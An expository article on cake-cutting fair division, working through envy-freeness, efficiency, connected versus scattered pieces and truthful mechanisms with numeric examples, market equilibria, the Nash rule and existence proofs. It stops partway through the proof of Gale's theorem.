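# Connected and disconnected pieces in envy-free, efficient division, and whether a fair rule can avoid fragmentation

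## What it means to divide a cake fairly, efficiently and in one piece each

Cake cutting is the part of fair-division theory that studies how to divide a single good among people who value its parts differently. The "cake" stands for land, broadcasting time, hours on a shared machine, or anything else that can be split at any point. The simplest procedure, "I cut, you choose", goes back at least to the Book of Genesis, where Abraham and Lot divide land in roughly that way. The modern theory began in the 1940s, when the Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus and his students Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster looked for methods that would work for more than two people.

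People sharing a cake may want a division in which nobody envies anyone else's share, nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off, and each person gets one unbroken piece. If they have to be asked what they value, they may also want a rule under which nobody gains by lying. Each of these goals is reasonable, but they are hard to meet together.

### The model

The cake is the interval from 0 to 1. Each person has a value density, a nonnegative function describing how much that person values the cake around each point. The value of a piece is the area under the density over that piece. The whole cake is worth 1 to everyone, so a piece worth 0.4 to someone is 40% of the cake by that person's own measure. Two separate pieces are together worth the sum of their values. A single point is worth nothing, so cutting destroys no value.

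*Better Ways to Cut a Cake* (Brams, Jones and Klamler, 2007) uses a cake that is vanilla on the left half and chocolate on the right. Two people, here called Ann and Ben, divide it. Ann likes vanilla twice as much as chocolate, so her value density is 4/3 on the left half and 2/3 on the right. Ben likes both flavours equally, so his is 1 everywhere. The leftmost quarter of the cake is worth 1/3 to Ann and 1/4 to Ben.

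Both densities are piecewise-constant, meaning that the cake can be cut into finitely many segments on which each density is constant. Such a density is easy to write down and hand to a referee. A density is piecewise-uniform if its owner also values every segment either at one fixed rate or at zero. For example, someone whose computing job can't start before noon and must finish by six values every minute in that window equally and no minute outside it. Ann and Ben, however, have everywhere-positive values, since each gives some value to every stretch of the cake. Many authors call such people "hungry".

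A connected piece is a single unbroken interval, and a connected division gives each person one such piece. Dividing a cake this way among n people takes n − 1 cuts. In *Contiguous Cake Cutting*, Goldberg, Hollender and Suksompong (2019) describe such a division by listing the n − 1 cut points in order and specifying who gets which interval. A scattered piece consists of two or more separated intervals.

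Early proofs that fair divisions exist put no limit on how finely the cake could be cut. The mathematician Walter Stromquist objected in 1980, in a line that Goldberg and colleagues quote, that somebody hoping for a modest interval "may be presented instead with a countable union of crumbs". Some goods are useless in fragments. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai (2017) point out in *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting* that a family can build a house on one decent plot but not on a collection of small patches. A department that books a conference room wants it for one uninterrupted stretch. Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026), in *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, give the similar example of a user who needs a single period of access to a shared facility.

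A connected share can still be unusable. *Fair and Square* (2014), a paper on two-dimensional cakes, gives the example of a plot 10 metres wide and 1,000 metres long, which is a full hectare in one piece but hard to build a house on. The interval model leaves out shape and represents only whether a share is broken up.

### Envy and fair shares

A division is envy-free if each person values their own share at least as much as anyone else's. In symbols, vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for every two people i and j, where Aᵢ is person i's share and vᵢ measures how much person i values a share. Each comparison uses only one person's values, so nobody has to decide whether Ann enjoys cake more than Ben does.

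Suppose Ann gets everything to the left of a cut and Ben gets the rest. Ann is free of envy once the cut is at 3/8 or further right, because the stretch from 0 to 3/8 is worth 4/3 × 3/8 = 1/2 to her. Ben is free of envy as long as the cut is at 1/2 or further left. Any cut between 3/8 and 1/2 therefore works. (With Ann on the right, no cut works.)

Cut-and-choose always produces such a division. One person cuts the cake into two pieces that they value equally, and the other takes the piece they prefer. If Ann cuts, she cuts at 3/8, and Ben takes the right-hand piece, which he values at 5/8. If Ben cuts, he cuts at 1/2, and Ann takes the vanilla half, which she values at 2/3. Either way, the cutter gets a piece they value at exactly 1/2. No procedure this simple exists for larger groups, but connected envy-free divisions exist for any number of people, as Filos-Ratsikas, Latifian and colleagues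 (2026) recall in *Envy-Free Cake-Cutting for Five Agents*.

Proportionality, an older and weaker idea of fairness, requires that each of n people get at least 1/n of the cake's value by their own measure. When the whole cake is given out, envy-freeness implies proportionality. Each person's values for the n shares add up to 1, so the average share is worth 1/n to them. In an envy-free division, they value their own share at least as much as any other, so it is worth at least 1/n to them.

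With two people, the converse also holds. If my share is worth at least half to me, yours is worth at most half to me, so I don't envy you. With three people, the converse can fail. Suppose two of them value the cake evenly and the third wants only the last sixth. If one of the first two gets the interval from 0 to 1/3, the other gets the interval from 1/3 to 5/6, and the third person gets the last sixth, everyone has at least a third of the cake by their own measure. But the person with the first piece envies the person with the second, because they value that piece at half the cake.

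The condition that the whole cake is given out excludes free disposal, which lets a rule leave part of the cake unassigned. Under free disposal, a rule that throws the entire cake away is envy-free, even though everybody gets nothing. Free disposal is harmless for some goods, such as machine time, but *Truthful Fair Division without Free Disposal* (Bei, Huzhang and Suksompong, 2018) argues that it suits land badly, because two hostile neighbours will fight over a strip left unassigned.

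### Two benchmarks of efficiency

A division is Pareto-optimal if no other feasible division makes somebody better off and nobody worse off (Endriss 2010, *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*). Endriss adds that this is a weak test, because giving everything to one person passes it whenever that person always prefers more to less. So efficiency is only interesting alongside fairness. In cake cutting, a good deal also depends on which divisions count as feasible.

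A division is fully efficient if it is Pareto-optimal among all divisions, including disconnected ones. A connected division is efficient among connected divisions if no other connected division is better for somebody and worse for nobody. A fully efficient connected division is also efficient among connected divisions, because these are a subset of all divisions, but the converse is false.

The distinction makes no difference on the vanilla and chocolate cake, because every envy-free cut between 3/8 and 1/2 gives a fully efficient division. Ben cares only about length, so he will agree to a swap only if he gets at least as much length as he gives up. Ann has only vanilla, her favourite, so she can't gain from a swap on those terms.

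In the next cake, from Hill (2008), *Counterexamples in Cake-Cutting*, the tastes are rearranged into stripes. The entries show how much each person values each quarter.

| | 0 to 1/4 | 1/4 to 1/2 | 1/2 to 3/4 | 3/4 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Ben | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Both people see the midpoint as the place that halves the cake, so a single cut there gives each of them 0.5, whichever half they get. If the cut is moved either way, the smaller piece is worth less than 0.5 to whoever gets it, so no connected division gives one person more than 0.5 without giving the other less. The midpoint cut is therefore efficient among connected divisions. It is far from efficient when pieces can be disconnected, because Ann could take the first and third quarters and Ben the second and fourth, giving each of them 0.8.

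Hill's cake came out of a dispute with Brams and colleagues, who had called cut-and-choose efficient. They defined a division as efficient if no other allocation is better for one person without making the other worse off. Hill applied that definition literally and used the stripes to challenge a newer procedure of theirs, which makes the same cut here. But Brams and colleagues were thinking of divisions with the minimum number of cuts, and in one passage they write of efficiency "with respect to parallel, vertical cuts". The stripes do not refute their claim if efficiency is understood in that narrower sense.

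Even Hill, the critic, uses "Pareto-optimal" loosely. Hill's shorter note, *Cutting Cakes Correctly* (2008), mentions that efficiency among divisions with n − 1 cuts has its own name, "C-efficient", but a few lines later it states flatly that cut-and-choose is Pareto-optimal on an interval when values are continuous and people agree about which parts are worthless. This is true among connected divisions, but the striped cake is a counterexample when disconnected pieces are allowed.

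This does not resolve the whole dispute, because Hill also gives a cake on which cut-and-choose fails the weaker benchmark. Ann values the cake evenly, and Ben values only the two outer quarters, equally. Ann cuts in the middle, and each gets a piece they value at 1/2. Giving Ben only the left quarter would leave him at 1/2 and raise Ann to 3/4, and both pieces would still be connected. This improvement is possible because the middle half of the cake is worth nothing to Ben.

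Brams later removed the ambiguity. In *Cutting a Pie Is Not a Piece of Cake*, Barbanel, Brams and Stromquist (2009) use the word "undominated" and say explicitly that they compare a division only with other connected divisions, so a scattered division may still be better for everyone.

The right benchmark depends on what people can do with a scattered piece. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai distinguish an additive model, in which a share is worth the sum of its parts, from a connected model, in which it is worth only as much as its best single interval because its owner can use only one. In the stripes example, Ann's two quarters are worth 0.8 to her under the additive model but only 0.4 under the connected model, where she would rather have her half of the cake. For building plots, efficiency among connected divisions is probably the only benchmark that makes sense. For broadcasters who could fill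 two separate slots, full efficiency is the right benchmark, and the gap between 0.5 and 0.8 is the value lost by keeping each share in one piece.

### Cut-and-choose and the temptation to lie

So far everyone's values have been known. In practice somebody has to ask, and people can lie.

In a simple example from Bei and colleagues, the cutter values the whole cake evenly. If she is honest, she cuts at 1/2 and ends up with half. But if she knows that the chooser wants only the leftmost quarter, she can cut at 1/4 instead. The chooser takes the left piece, which contains everything he wants, and she keeps three quarters of the cake.

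Nobody is hurt in this instance, and the outcome is still envy-free. But the cutter has to guess the chooser's tastes. If he values the cake evenly, he takes the large piece and leaves her with a quarter. The trick doesn't require a chooser who finds most of the cake worthless. On the vanilla and chocolate cake, if Ann knows Ben's tastes, she can cut just to the left of 1/2. Ben still prefers the right-hand piece, and Ann keeps almost all the vanilla, which is worth nearly 2/3 to her instead of the 1/2 she would get by cutting honestly.

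Formally, a rule (also called a "mechanism") is a function that takes everyone's reported density and returns a division. Cut-and-choose becomes a rule if a referee cuts at the point that halves the cutter's reported value and then gives the chooser the piece he reports valuing more. In the example of Bei and colleagues, the cutter gets her cut at 1/4 by reporting a density of 2 on the leftmost quarter and 2/3 on the rest. The chooser cannot gain this way, because his report does not affect where the cut falls.

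A rule is truthful if no one can ever gain by reporting false values, whatever the others report. Bu, Song and Tao (2021) explain in *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms* that envy-freeness is judged by the *reported* densities, which are all the referee can see, while any gain from lying is judged by the liar's *true* density.

Older papers use a much weaker notion of truthfulness. Brams and colleagues call a procedure strategy-proof unless some lie makes a person "assuredly do better", whatever the other person's values are. Hill objected that every fair procedure meets this definition. Whatever lie Ann tells, Ben's values might match it exactly, and then she may receive the piece she truly likes less, which is worth at most half the cake to her. So no lie is certain to get her more than a fair share. Cut-and-choose is strategy-proof in this sense but not truthful in the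 strong sense. Chen, Lai and colleagues introduced the strong sense to cake cutting in *Truth, justice, and cake cutting* (2013), where they also asked whether a procedure can be both truthful in that sense and fair.

A rule with free disposal may discard some of the cake, which gives it more ways to discourage lies. A proof that no truthful rule exists is therefore stronger if it covers rules with free disposal, and a truthful rule is a stronger result if it works without discarding any cake.

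Some of these goals are easy to meet if others are dropped. Cutting the cake into equal lengths and handing them out in alphabetical order is connected and truthful, because the referee ignores the reports, but it can leave plenty of envy. Giving the whole cake to one person who values every part of it is connected, truthful and fully efficient, but unfair. Allowing scattered pieces helps with efficiency, because an envy-free and fully efficient division then always exists. However, the existence of such a division for known values doesn't guarantee a rule that people can't manipulate.

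Is there a rule that, for every list of densities people might report, gives each person a single interval, leaves nobody envious, is efficient (fully, or at least among connected divisions), and never rewards a false report? If not, which of the four requirements has to be dropped?

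## Striped cakes, where efficiency requires scattered pieces

Full efficiency and connected pieces can conflict even when a referee knows everyone's true values, so this section leaves the problem of lying for later. Hill's striped cake was one example. Simpler stripes make the cuts easy to count, which shows how severe the conflict can be.

### Chocolate at both ends

*N-Person Cake-Cutting* (Brams, Jones and Klamler, 2011) describes a cake that is vanilla in the middle half and chocolate in the quarter at each end. Ann likes chocolate twice as much as vanilla, and Ben likes vanilla twice as much as chocolate. Ann's density is therefore 4/3 on chocolate and 2/3 on vanilla, while Ben's is 2/3 on chocolate and 4/3 on vanilla.

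Two cuts, at 1/4 and 3/4, separate the flavours. Ann takes both ends, which are worth 4/3 × 1/2 = 2/3 to her. Ben takes the middle, which is worth 2/3 to him. Each values the other's share at 1/3, so neither envies the other.

As on Hill's cake, both people see the midpoint as halving the cake, so a single cut anywhere else leaves someone with less than 1/2. The midpoint cut is therefore the only envy-free connected division, and it gives each person 1/2, when both could have had 2/3 with scattered pieces.

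### Recognising a fully efficient division

If Ann holds some vanilla and Ben holds some chocolate, they can swap equal lengths and both gain, because each gives up cake with density 2/3 and receives cake with density 4/3. So in a fully efficient division, either Ann has all the chocolate or Ben has all the vanilla.

Every division of that kind is fully efficient. If Ann has all the chocolate, Ben can only offer her vanilla. She wants at least two units of vanilla for each unit of chocolate, and he will give at most half a unit, so no trade would benefit both. The same reasoning works if Ben has all the vanilla.

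Barbanel and Brams (2011) prove a general version in *Two-Person Cake-Cutting* for two people whose values are positive everywhere. Their condition uses the ratio of Ann's density to Ben's at each point of the cake. A division is fully efficient exactly when, for some threshold, the ratio is at least the threshold throughout Ann's share and at most the threshold throughout Ben's. Parts where the ratio equals the threshold can go to either person. If no threshold works, Ann must hold a piece where the ratio is lower than in some piece of Ben's. Ann and Ben can trim these two pieces until Ann values them equally and then swap them, which leaves Ann no worse off and Ben better off.

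On the chocolate and vanilla cake, the ratio is 2 on chocolate and 1/2 on vanilla. The number of cuts depends on how often the ratio crosses the threshold from one end of the cake to the other. If all the vanilla lies to the left of all the chocolate, the ratio crosses once. With chocolate at both ends it crosses twice, and on Hill's four stripes it crosses three times.

These cuts become necessary when an efficient division must also be envy-free, which for two people means that each gets at least 1/2. Efficiency alone doesn't require them, since giving Ann the whole cake is fully efficient. If Ann has all the chocolate, Ben gets only vanilla and needs a length of at least 3/8, or three quarters of the vanilla, to reach 1/2. Likewise, if Ben has all the vanilla, Ann needs at least three quarters of the chocolate. Every envy-free, fully efficient division of this cake takes one of these two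 forms.

### More stripes, more cuts

Now suppose we shrink the cake to 1/k of its length and lay k copies end to end. The chocolate ends of neighbouring copies merge, so the new cake has k vanilla stripes of length 1/(2k), chocolate stripes of the same length between them, and a chocolate stripe of half that length at each end. The total amount of each flavour hasn't changed, so the two forms above are still the only possibilities.

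Suppose Ann has all the chocolate. Ben needs three quarters of the vanilla, so he must take some from at least three quarters of the vanilla stripes. Each of those stripes has Ann's chocolate on both sides, so separating his part from hers requires at least two cuts per stripe, or at least 3k/2 cuts in all. The same minimum applies if Ben has all the vanilla and Ann needs three quarters of the chocolate, because each full chocolate stripe she shares in requires two cuts and each half-width end requires one.

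When k is a multiple of 4, exactly 3k/2 cuts are enough. Ben takes three quarters of the vanilla stripes whole, worth exactly 1/2 to him, and Ann takes everything else, worth 3/4 to her.

| Copies of the pattern | Cuts in a connected division | Fewest cuts in an envy-free, fully efficient division |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 20 | 1 | 30 |
| 100 | 1 | 150 |

So there is no limit on the number of cuts that depends only on the number of people, whether there are two people or more. For larger groups, we can extend the cake at the right-hand end with one segment for each newcomer, which only that newcomer values. A fully efficient division gives the newcomers their own segments and leaves the stripes to Ann and Ben, who need as many cuts as before.

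The unbounded number of cuts comes from requiring fairness and full efficiency together. Fairness alone never requires it, because a connected envy-free division needs only n − 1 cuts. Even under a much stricter kind of fairness, where every person values every share at exactly 1/n, the number of cuts is bounded for a given n. Noga Alon proved this in 1987, as *Fairly Dividing a Cake after Some Parts Were Burnt in the Oven* (2017) recounts.

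The gain from full efficiency, however, does not grow with the number of stripes. For any number of copies, the midpoint cut gives each person a value of 1/2, and separating the flavours completely gives each 2/3. With 100 copies, a fully efficient and envy-free division leaves each person with at least 75 separate intervals. Swapping one full chocolate stripe from Ben's half for one vanilla stripe from Ann's half raises each person's value by only 1/300. If every cut takes even a little money or time, such as to build a fence or change users on a shared machine, Ann and Ben would probably stop well short of full efficiency.

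On other cakes, a few more cuts help a lot. *Counterexamples in the theory of fair division* (2009) gives a three-person example in which five cuts instead of two can give each person 80% of the cake by their own measure, and calls it "debatable" whether a division should stick to n − 1 cuts in such a case.

### Weller's theorem and a market with equal incomes

Weller's theorem, from *Fair division of a measurable space* (1985), guarantees that an envy-free, fully efficient division exists when people accept scattered pieces. It holds for any number of people and any value densities.

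The theorem is easiest to understand as a market. The referee gives everybody the same amount of play money and puts a price on every bit of the cake. People spend all their money on the bits that give them the most value per coin. At most prices, several people will want the same bits and nobody will want some of the others, but at the right prices the purchases use up the whole cake without overlapping. Economists call this outcome a competitive equilibrium from equal incomes.

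Such a division is envy-free because everyone has the same income. Ann could have bought Ben's share but chose her own, so she doesn't value his more than hers.

It is also fully efficient. Anything Ann likes better than her own share costs more than her income, and anything she likes equally well costs at least her income. The same is true of everyone else. So the shares in a division that was better for somebody and worse for nobody would cost more in total than all the incomes combined. This is impossible, because the incomes add up to the price of the whole cake, and the shares in any division can't cost more than that.

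On the cake with chocolate at both ends, the right price is the same everywhere. Ann spends her money on chocolate and Ben spends his on vanilla, and each can afford exactly half the length of the cake.

Weller's original version of the theorem was slightly weaker. It called a division Pareto-optimal if no other division was better for *everyone*, and it required only that nobody could afford a more valuable share. *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting* (Segal-Halevi and Sziklai, 2015) shows that these conditions can leave a slice with someone who doesn't value it. In its example, three slices are priced at 0.2, 0.8 and 1, and each person has an income of 1. Ann wants only the first slice. Ben values the second at 10 and the third at 20. If Ann buys the first two slices and Ben buys the third, neither can afford anything better, yet Ann has a slice that is worth nothing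 to her and 10 to Ben. The rule that people buy only what gives them the most value per coin excludes this division, because Ann gets no value for the 0.8 she spends on the second slice.

### Maximising the product of values

The Nash rule, which doesn't involve money, picks a division that maximizes the product of everyone's values. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai prove that, when scattered pieces are allowed, it selects exactly the same divisions as the equal-income market.

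To see why, suppose a division maximizes the product V_A × V_B, where V_A is Ann's value for her share and V_B is Ben's value for his. If Ann values a tiny bit of Ben's share at a and Ben values it at b, moving it to Ann would raise her value by the fraction a/V_A and lower his by the fraction b/V_B. The move can't increase the product, so a/V_A can't be more than b/V_B.

We can price each bit at its owner's value for it divided by the owner's value for their whole share. The bit of Ben's cake then costs b/V_B. Every share costs 1, so the incomes are equal. Ann gets V_A of value per coin from her own share and, by the inequality, she would get no more than that from Ben's. The same argument works for any two people, so this is a market equilibrium.

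This also gives a short proof of Weller's theorem. A division with the largest product always exists, by a 1961 theorem of Lester Dubins and Edwin Spanier, and it forms an equilibrium with the prices just described.

Maximising the *sum* of everyone's values also gives a fully efficient division, but possibly an unfair one. One remedy is to choose the envy-free division with the largest sum. *On Maxsum Fair Cake Divisions* (Brams, Feldman and colleagues, 2012) shows that this division is always fully efficient for two people, but not always for three. The counterexample has three equal segments and three people, here called Ann, Ben and Cara.

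| | First third | Second third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 51/101 | 50/101 | 0 |
| Ben | 50/101 | 51/101 | 0 |
| Cara | 51/111 | 10/111 | 50/111 |

Giving Ann the first third, Ben the second and Cara the last makes the sum as large as possible, but Cara slightly envies Ann. The envy-free division with the largest sum removes that envy by giving Ann and Ben some of each of the first two thirds, which makes Ann's share less attractive to Cara. But Ann and Ben could then both gain by trading back, so the division isn't fully efficient.

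For the same problem, the Nash rule gives Cara 1/102 of the first third and all of the last. She then values her own share and Ann's equally, at 50.5/111. The corresponding prices are 102/101 for the first third, 1 for the second and 100/101 for the last. The result is envy-free and fully efficient, but Cara's share now includes a sliver, about 0.3% of the cake's length, that other people's pieces separate from the rest of her share.

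### The Nash rule with connected pieces

Maximising the product over connected divisions only, to avoid such slivers, can be unfair. Segal-Halevi and Sziklai show this in their paper on connected pieces, using a cake of six equal slices. The whole cake is worth 12 to each person.

| | Slice 1 | Slice 2 | Slice 3 | Slice 4 | Slice 5 | Slice 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's value | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
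| Ben's value | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Market price | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose scattered pieces are allowed and each person has 4 coins to spend. Ann buys the four outer slices because they give her 2 units of value per coin, while a central slice gives her only 1. Ben buys the two central slices, which give him 2 units per coin, compared with 1 for an outer slice. Each pays 4 coins for a share they value at 8, so the product of their values is 64.

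With a single cut, only a cut in the middle gives both people at least 6. Each then gets exactly 6, for a product of 36. If Ann instead gets two slices at one end and Ben gets the other four, she gets 4 and he gets 10, for a product of 40, the highest possible when the cut must fall between slices. If the cut can fall inside a slice, the product is highest when it falls a quarter of the way into the third slice from Ann's end. Ann then gets 4.5 and Ben gets 9, for a product of 40.5.

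In both cases Ann gets less than half the cake by her own measure, so the division isn't even proportional. The middle cut is envy-free and efficient among connected divisions, but the Nash rule selects a different cut because it raises Ben's value by a larger proportion than it lowers Ann's. The argument for fairness fails here because it relied on moving any small bit of cake from one person to another, and with connected pieces only bits next to the cut can move. An equal-income market equilibrium also may not exist when everyone must buy a single interval.

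### How many cuts are enough

Any limit on the number of cuts must depend on the number of segments as well as the number of people. Suppose the cake consists of m segments and each of the n people has a constant density on each segment. Then some envy-free, fully efficient division uses at most (m − 1) + (n − 1) cuts.

The first term covers the m − 1 boundaries between neighbouring segments, and the second covers cuts inside segments. *Efficient Fair Division with Minimal Sharing* (Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi, 2019) shows that when people divide separate goods that can be jointly owned, such as houses, an envy-free, fully efficient division never needs more than n − 1 "sharings". A good with two owners counts as one sharing, a good with three owners as two, and so on. Each uniform segment of a cake behaves like one of these goods, and splitting it among r people takes r − 1 cuts.

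This is because some trades in a market equilibrium leave everyone equally well off. Say Ann and Ben each own part of segment 1 and part of segment 2. Since people buy only what gives them the most value per coin, both segments must give Ann the same value per coin, and likewise for Ben. Ann can therefore trade Ben one coin's worth of segment 1 for one coin's worth of segment 2, and neither gains or loses. They can keep trading until one of them has nothing left in one of the segments. This removes a sharing, and the division is still an equilibrium, so it is still envy-free and fully efficient.

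The same method works for longer loops, in which Ann shares a segment with Ben, Ben shares another with Cara, and Cara shares a third with Ann. Each person passes one coin's worth of cake to the next until someone runs out of the segment they are passing.

To count the sharings that remain after the trades, draw a dot for each of the n people and m segments, and link a person to a segment if they own part of it. Because the trades have removed every loop, the n + m dots have at most n + m − 1 links. Each segment has one link to its first owner, which accounts for m links. The other links, at most n − 1, are the sharings.

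The bound can't be lowered for every cake. If everyone values the whole cake evenly, there is one segment, and sharing it fairly among n people takes n − 1 cuts. But Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi found that more than half of the real cases they examined from Spliddit, a fair-division website, had a fair and fully efficient division with fewer than n − 1 sharings. *Cake Cutting Algorithms for Piecewise Constant and Piecewise Uniform Valuations* (Aziz and Ye, 2013) gives a fast market-based algorithm for finding such divisions when the cake is made of uniform segments.

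For the striped cake, which has 2k + 1 segments, the upper bound is 2k + 1 cuts. At least 3k/2 cuts are necessary, so the number of cuts needed grows in proportion to the number of stripes.

A cake with infinitely many stripes has no such bound, but it doesn't always need infinitely many cuts. In the paper with the chocolate-ended cake, Brams and colleagues write that two people have no fully efficient division if their density curves cross infinitely often, because each extra cut brings the sum of their values closer to its maximum without reaching it. That argument is about the largest possible sum, but a division can be fully efficient without reaching that sum.

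For a counterexample, let Ann and Ben keep their tastes, and let chocolate and vanilla alternate in stripes of length 1/4, 1/4, 1/8, 1/8, 1/16, 1/16 and so on, starting with chocolate. Ben takes the first two vanilla stripes, which make up three quarters of all the vanilla, and Ann takes everything else. This division takes four cuts. It is envy-free and fully efficient, because Ann has all the chocolate and Ben values his share at exactly half the cake. They have to separate every stripe only if they insist on getting 2/3 each.

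## Cakes whose every part has value to everyone

On the striped cakes, Ann and Ben needed many cuts because they wanted full efficiency. If they compare connected divisions only with each other, and everyone values every stretch of the cake, fairness and efficiency no longer conflict. A connected envy-free division always exists, and every such division is efficient in this sense. Existence is hard to prove, but the proof of efficiency takes only a few lines.

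### Why a connected envy-free division exists

Cut-and-choose always gives two people a connected envy-free division. With three people, it is not obvious that one exists, because there are two cuts, and moving one to stop Ann envying Ben may make Cara envy Ann.

Walter Stromquist and Douglas Woodall independently proved in 1980 that suitable cuts exist for any number of people. Their theorem doesn't require every part of the cake to have value to everyone, so it covers every cake in the model used here. Stromquist's proof used a fixed-point theorem from topology. *Rental Harmony* (Su, 1999) presents a more elementary proof by Forest Simmons, based on a fact about labelled triangles that Emanuel Sperner published in 1928.

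Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are sharing the cake. Two cuts make three pieces, numbered from left to right, whose lengths add up to 1. The possible lengths form a triangle. At each corner, one piece is the whole cake, and along each side, one piece is empty.

We split this triangle into many small triangles and assign each corner to Ann, Ben or Cara, so that every small triangle has one corner belonging to each person. Each corner represents a pair of cuts. We ask its owner which piece they would take if the cake were divided with those cuts, and label the corner with that piece's number: 1, 2 or 3.

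At each corner of the big triangle, one piece is the whole cake and the corner's owner takes it, so the three corners have the labels 1, 2 and 3. On the side where piece 3 is empty, nobody chooses piece 3, so only the labels 1 and 2 appear, and likewise for the other two sides. By Sperner's lemma, any labelling with these properties has at least one small triangle with all three labels. Ann, Ben and Cara choose three different pieces at the corners of that triangle, though each corner is a slightly different pair of cuts.

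The proof of the lemma treats the small triangles as rooms, and every edge with a 1 at one end and a 2 at the other as a door. Only the outer side from corner 1 to corner 2 can have doors. The label changes an odd number of times along that side, so it has an odd number of doors. A room with labels 1, 2 and 3 has exactly one door, and every other room has two or none.

Suppose someone enters through an outside door and keeps walking through doors for as long as they can. They never visit a room twice, so the walk must end, either in a room with all three labels or back outside through a different door. Each walk that ends outside uses two outside doors. Since the number of outside doors is odd, at least one walk must end in a room with all three labels.

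The last step repeats the procedure with smaller and smaller triangles. We can choose a sequence of fully labelled triangles that shrinks to a single point, with each person making the same choice in every triangle. Values change continuously as the cuts move, so at the limiting pair of cuts each person still likes their chosen piece at least as much as the others, which gives a connected envy-free division. For larger groups, the triangle becomes a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional shape, and the argument is nearly the same.

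The proof does not require values to be additive. Su assumes only that people prefer any nonempty piece to an empty one, and that if they prefer a piece at every step of a converging sequence of cuts, they also prefer it at the limit. The second condition rules out a cake with an unsplittable cherry that everyone wants.

Even the first condition is sometimes unnecessary. In *Envy-Free Cake Division Without Assuming the Players Prefer Nonempty Pieces*, Meunier and Zerbib (2018) consider guests who would rather have no cake but will take the smallest piece to be polite. They prove that an envy-free division exists for any mixture of these guests and ordinary ones if the total number of guests is prime or equal to 4.

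### A proof for three people with an anchor cut

In November 2026, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues gave a proof for three people that uses nothing more advanced than the intermediate value theorem, the fact that a continuous quantity can't go from positive to negative without passing through zero. The proof introduces the method behind their main result, an algorithm for five people that they obtained with the help of OpenAI's ChatGPT 6 Astra.

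For two people, the method resembles cut-and-choose. Each person marks the point that halves the cake by their own measure, and the referee cuts at the mark further to the right. The person who made that mark values both pieces equally and takes the right-hand one. The other person gets the left-hand piece, which is worth at least half the cake to them.

When every part of the cake has positive value to all three people, the referee first chooses any point m, called the anchor cut. The right piece runs from m to 1. Each person marks the point that halves the interval from 0 to m by their own measure, and the referee makes a second cut, ℓ, at the median of the three marks. The left piece runs from 0 to ℓ, and the middle piece runs from ℓ to m.

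Suppose the marks, from left to right, belong to Ben, Ann and Cara. The second cut is at Ann's mark, so she values the left and middle pieces equally. Ben's mark is at or to the left of the cut, so he values the left piece at least as much as the middle one. Cara's mark is at or to the right of the cut, so she values the middle piece at least as much as the left one.

Whichever person leaves, the other two can therefore share the left and middle pieces without envying each other:

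| Who leaves | Left piece | Middle piece |
|---|---|---|
| Ben | Ann | Cara |
| Ann | Ben | Cara |
| Cara | Ben | Ann |

The same holds for any other order of the marks, with the names changed. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues call this property robustness. Robustness does not determine how much anyone likes the right piece, which depends on the position of m.

For each person i, let gᵢ(m) be the value of the right piece minus the value of whichever of the other two pieces they like better. At m = 0, the right piece is the whole cake, so gᵢ(m) is 1 for all three people. At m = 1, it is empty, so gᵢ(m) is negative for all three. As m moves from 0 to 1, the halving marks and their median move continuously, so the values of the three pieces and the largest gᵢ(m) also change continuously. By the intermediate value theorem, the largest gᵢ(m) is zero at some m*.

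At m*, nobody likes the right piece better than their favourite of the other two, and at least one person likes it just as much. One such person gets the right piece and envies nobody. By robustness, the other two can share the left and middle pieces so that each gets their favourite of the two. They don't envy each other, and neither envies the owner of the right piece, which they value no more than their own. This completes the proof.

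The proof assumes that every part of the cake has positive value to everyone, which ensures that each person has exactly one halving mark and that it moves continuously. Someone who places no value on a stretch of cake might have a whole interval of possible marks. To cover that case, we can mix a small amount of uniform value into everyone's density, find an envy-free division, and then let the added amount shrink to zero. Some sequence of these divisions approaches a limit, which is envy-free for the original values.

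### The anchor cut at work

Suppose Ann values the cake evenly, Ben's value density is 3/2 on the left half and 1/2 on the right half, and Cara's is the reverse.

On this cake, Ann's mark for the second cut is at m/2. Ben's density never rises from left to right, so his mark is at m/2 or further left. Cara's density never falls, so hers is at m/2 or further right. The median is therefore always Ann's mark, and ℓ = m/2.

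As m slides to the right, everybody at first wants the right piece. Ben is the first to stop preferring it, at m = 4/9, where he values both it and the left piece at 1/3. Ann is next, at m = 2/3, where the three pieces have equal length. Cara still strictly prefers the right piece at that point. For m between 1/2 and 1, she values the middle piece at 5m/4 − 1/2 and the right piece at 3(1 − m)/2. These are equal when 11m/4 = 2, so m* = 8/11 and the second cut is at 4/11.

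The table gives each person's value for each piece, in twenty-seconds of the cake, with their own piece in bold.

| | 0 to 4/11 | 4/11 to 8/11 | 8/11 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 8 | **8** | 6 |
| Ben | **12** | 7 | 3 |
| Cara | 4 | 9 | **9** |

Cara takes the right piece because she is the one indifferent at m*. Ben prefers the left piece to the middle one and Ann values them equally, so Ben takes the left and Ann the middle. Ben's share is worth 6/11 to him, Ann's 4/11 to her, and Cara's 9/22 to her. No number in a row is larger than the bold one, so nobody envies anyone.

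### Gale's theorem

David Gale asked whether an envy-free division could also be efficient. Gale (1993) showed that every connected envy-free division of an interval is efficient among connected divisions. The version given here, for people who value every part of the cake, follows Barbanel and colleagues.

We compare a connected envy-free division with any other connected division. Suppose first that the new division uses the same intervals but assigns them differently. Each person then gets either their old interval or one that belonged to somebody else. Nobody gains, because nobody preferred another person's interval to their own.

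Now suppose the intervals are different. Then at least one new interval lies strictly inside an old one. Gale leaves this step to the reader, but we can check it by following the cuts from left to right.

If the first cut that has moved went left, the new interval that ends there starts where the old one did and stops sooner, so it lies strictly inside the old one. If that cut went right, some later boundary has not moved right, because the end of the cake can't move. The new interval that ends at the first such boundary starts later than the corresponding old one and stops no later, so it lies strictly inside that old interval.

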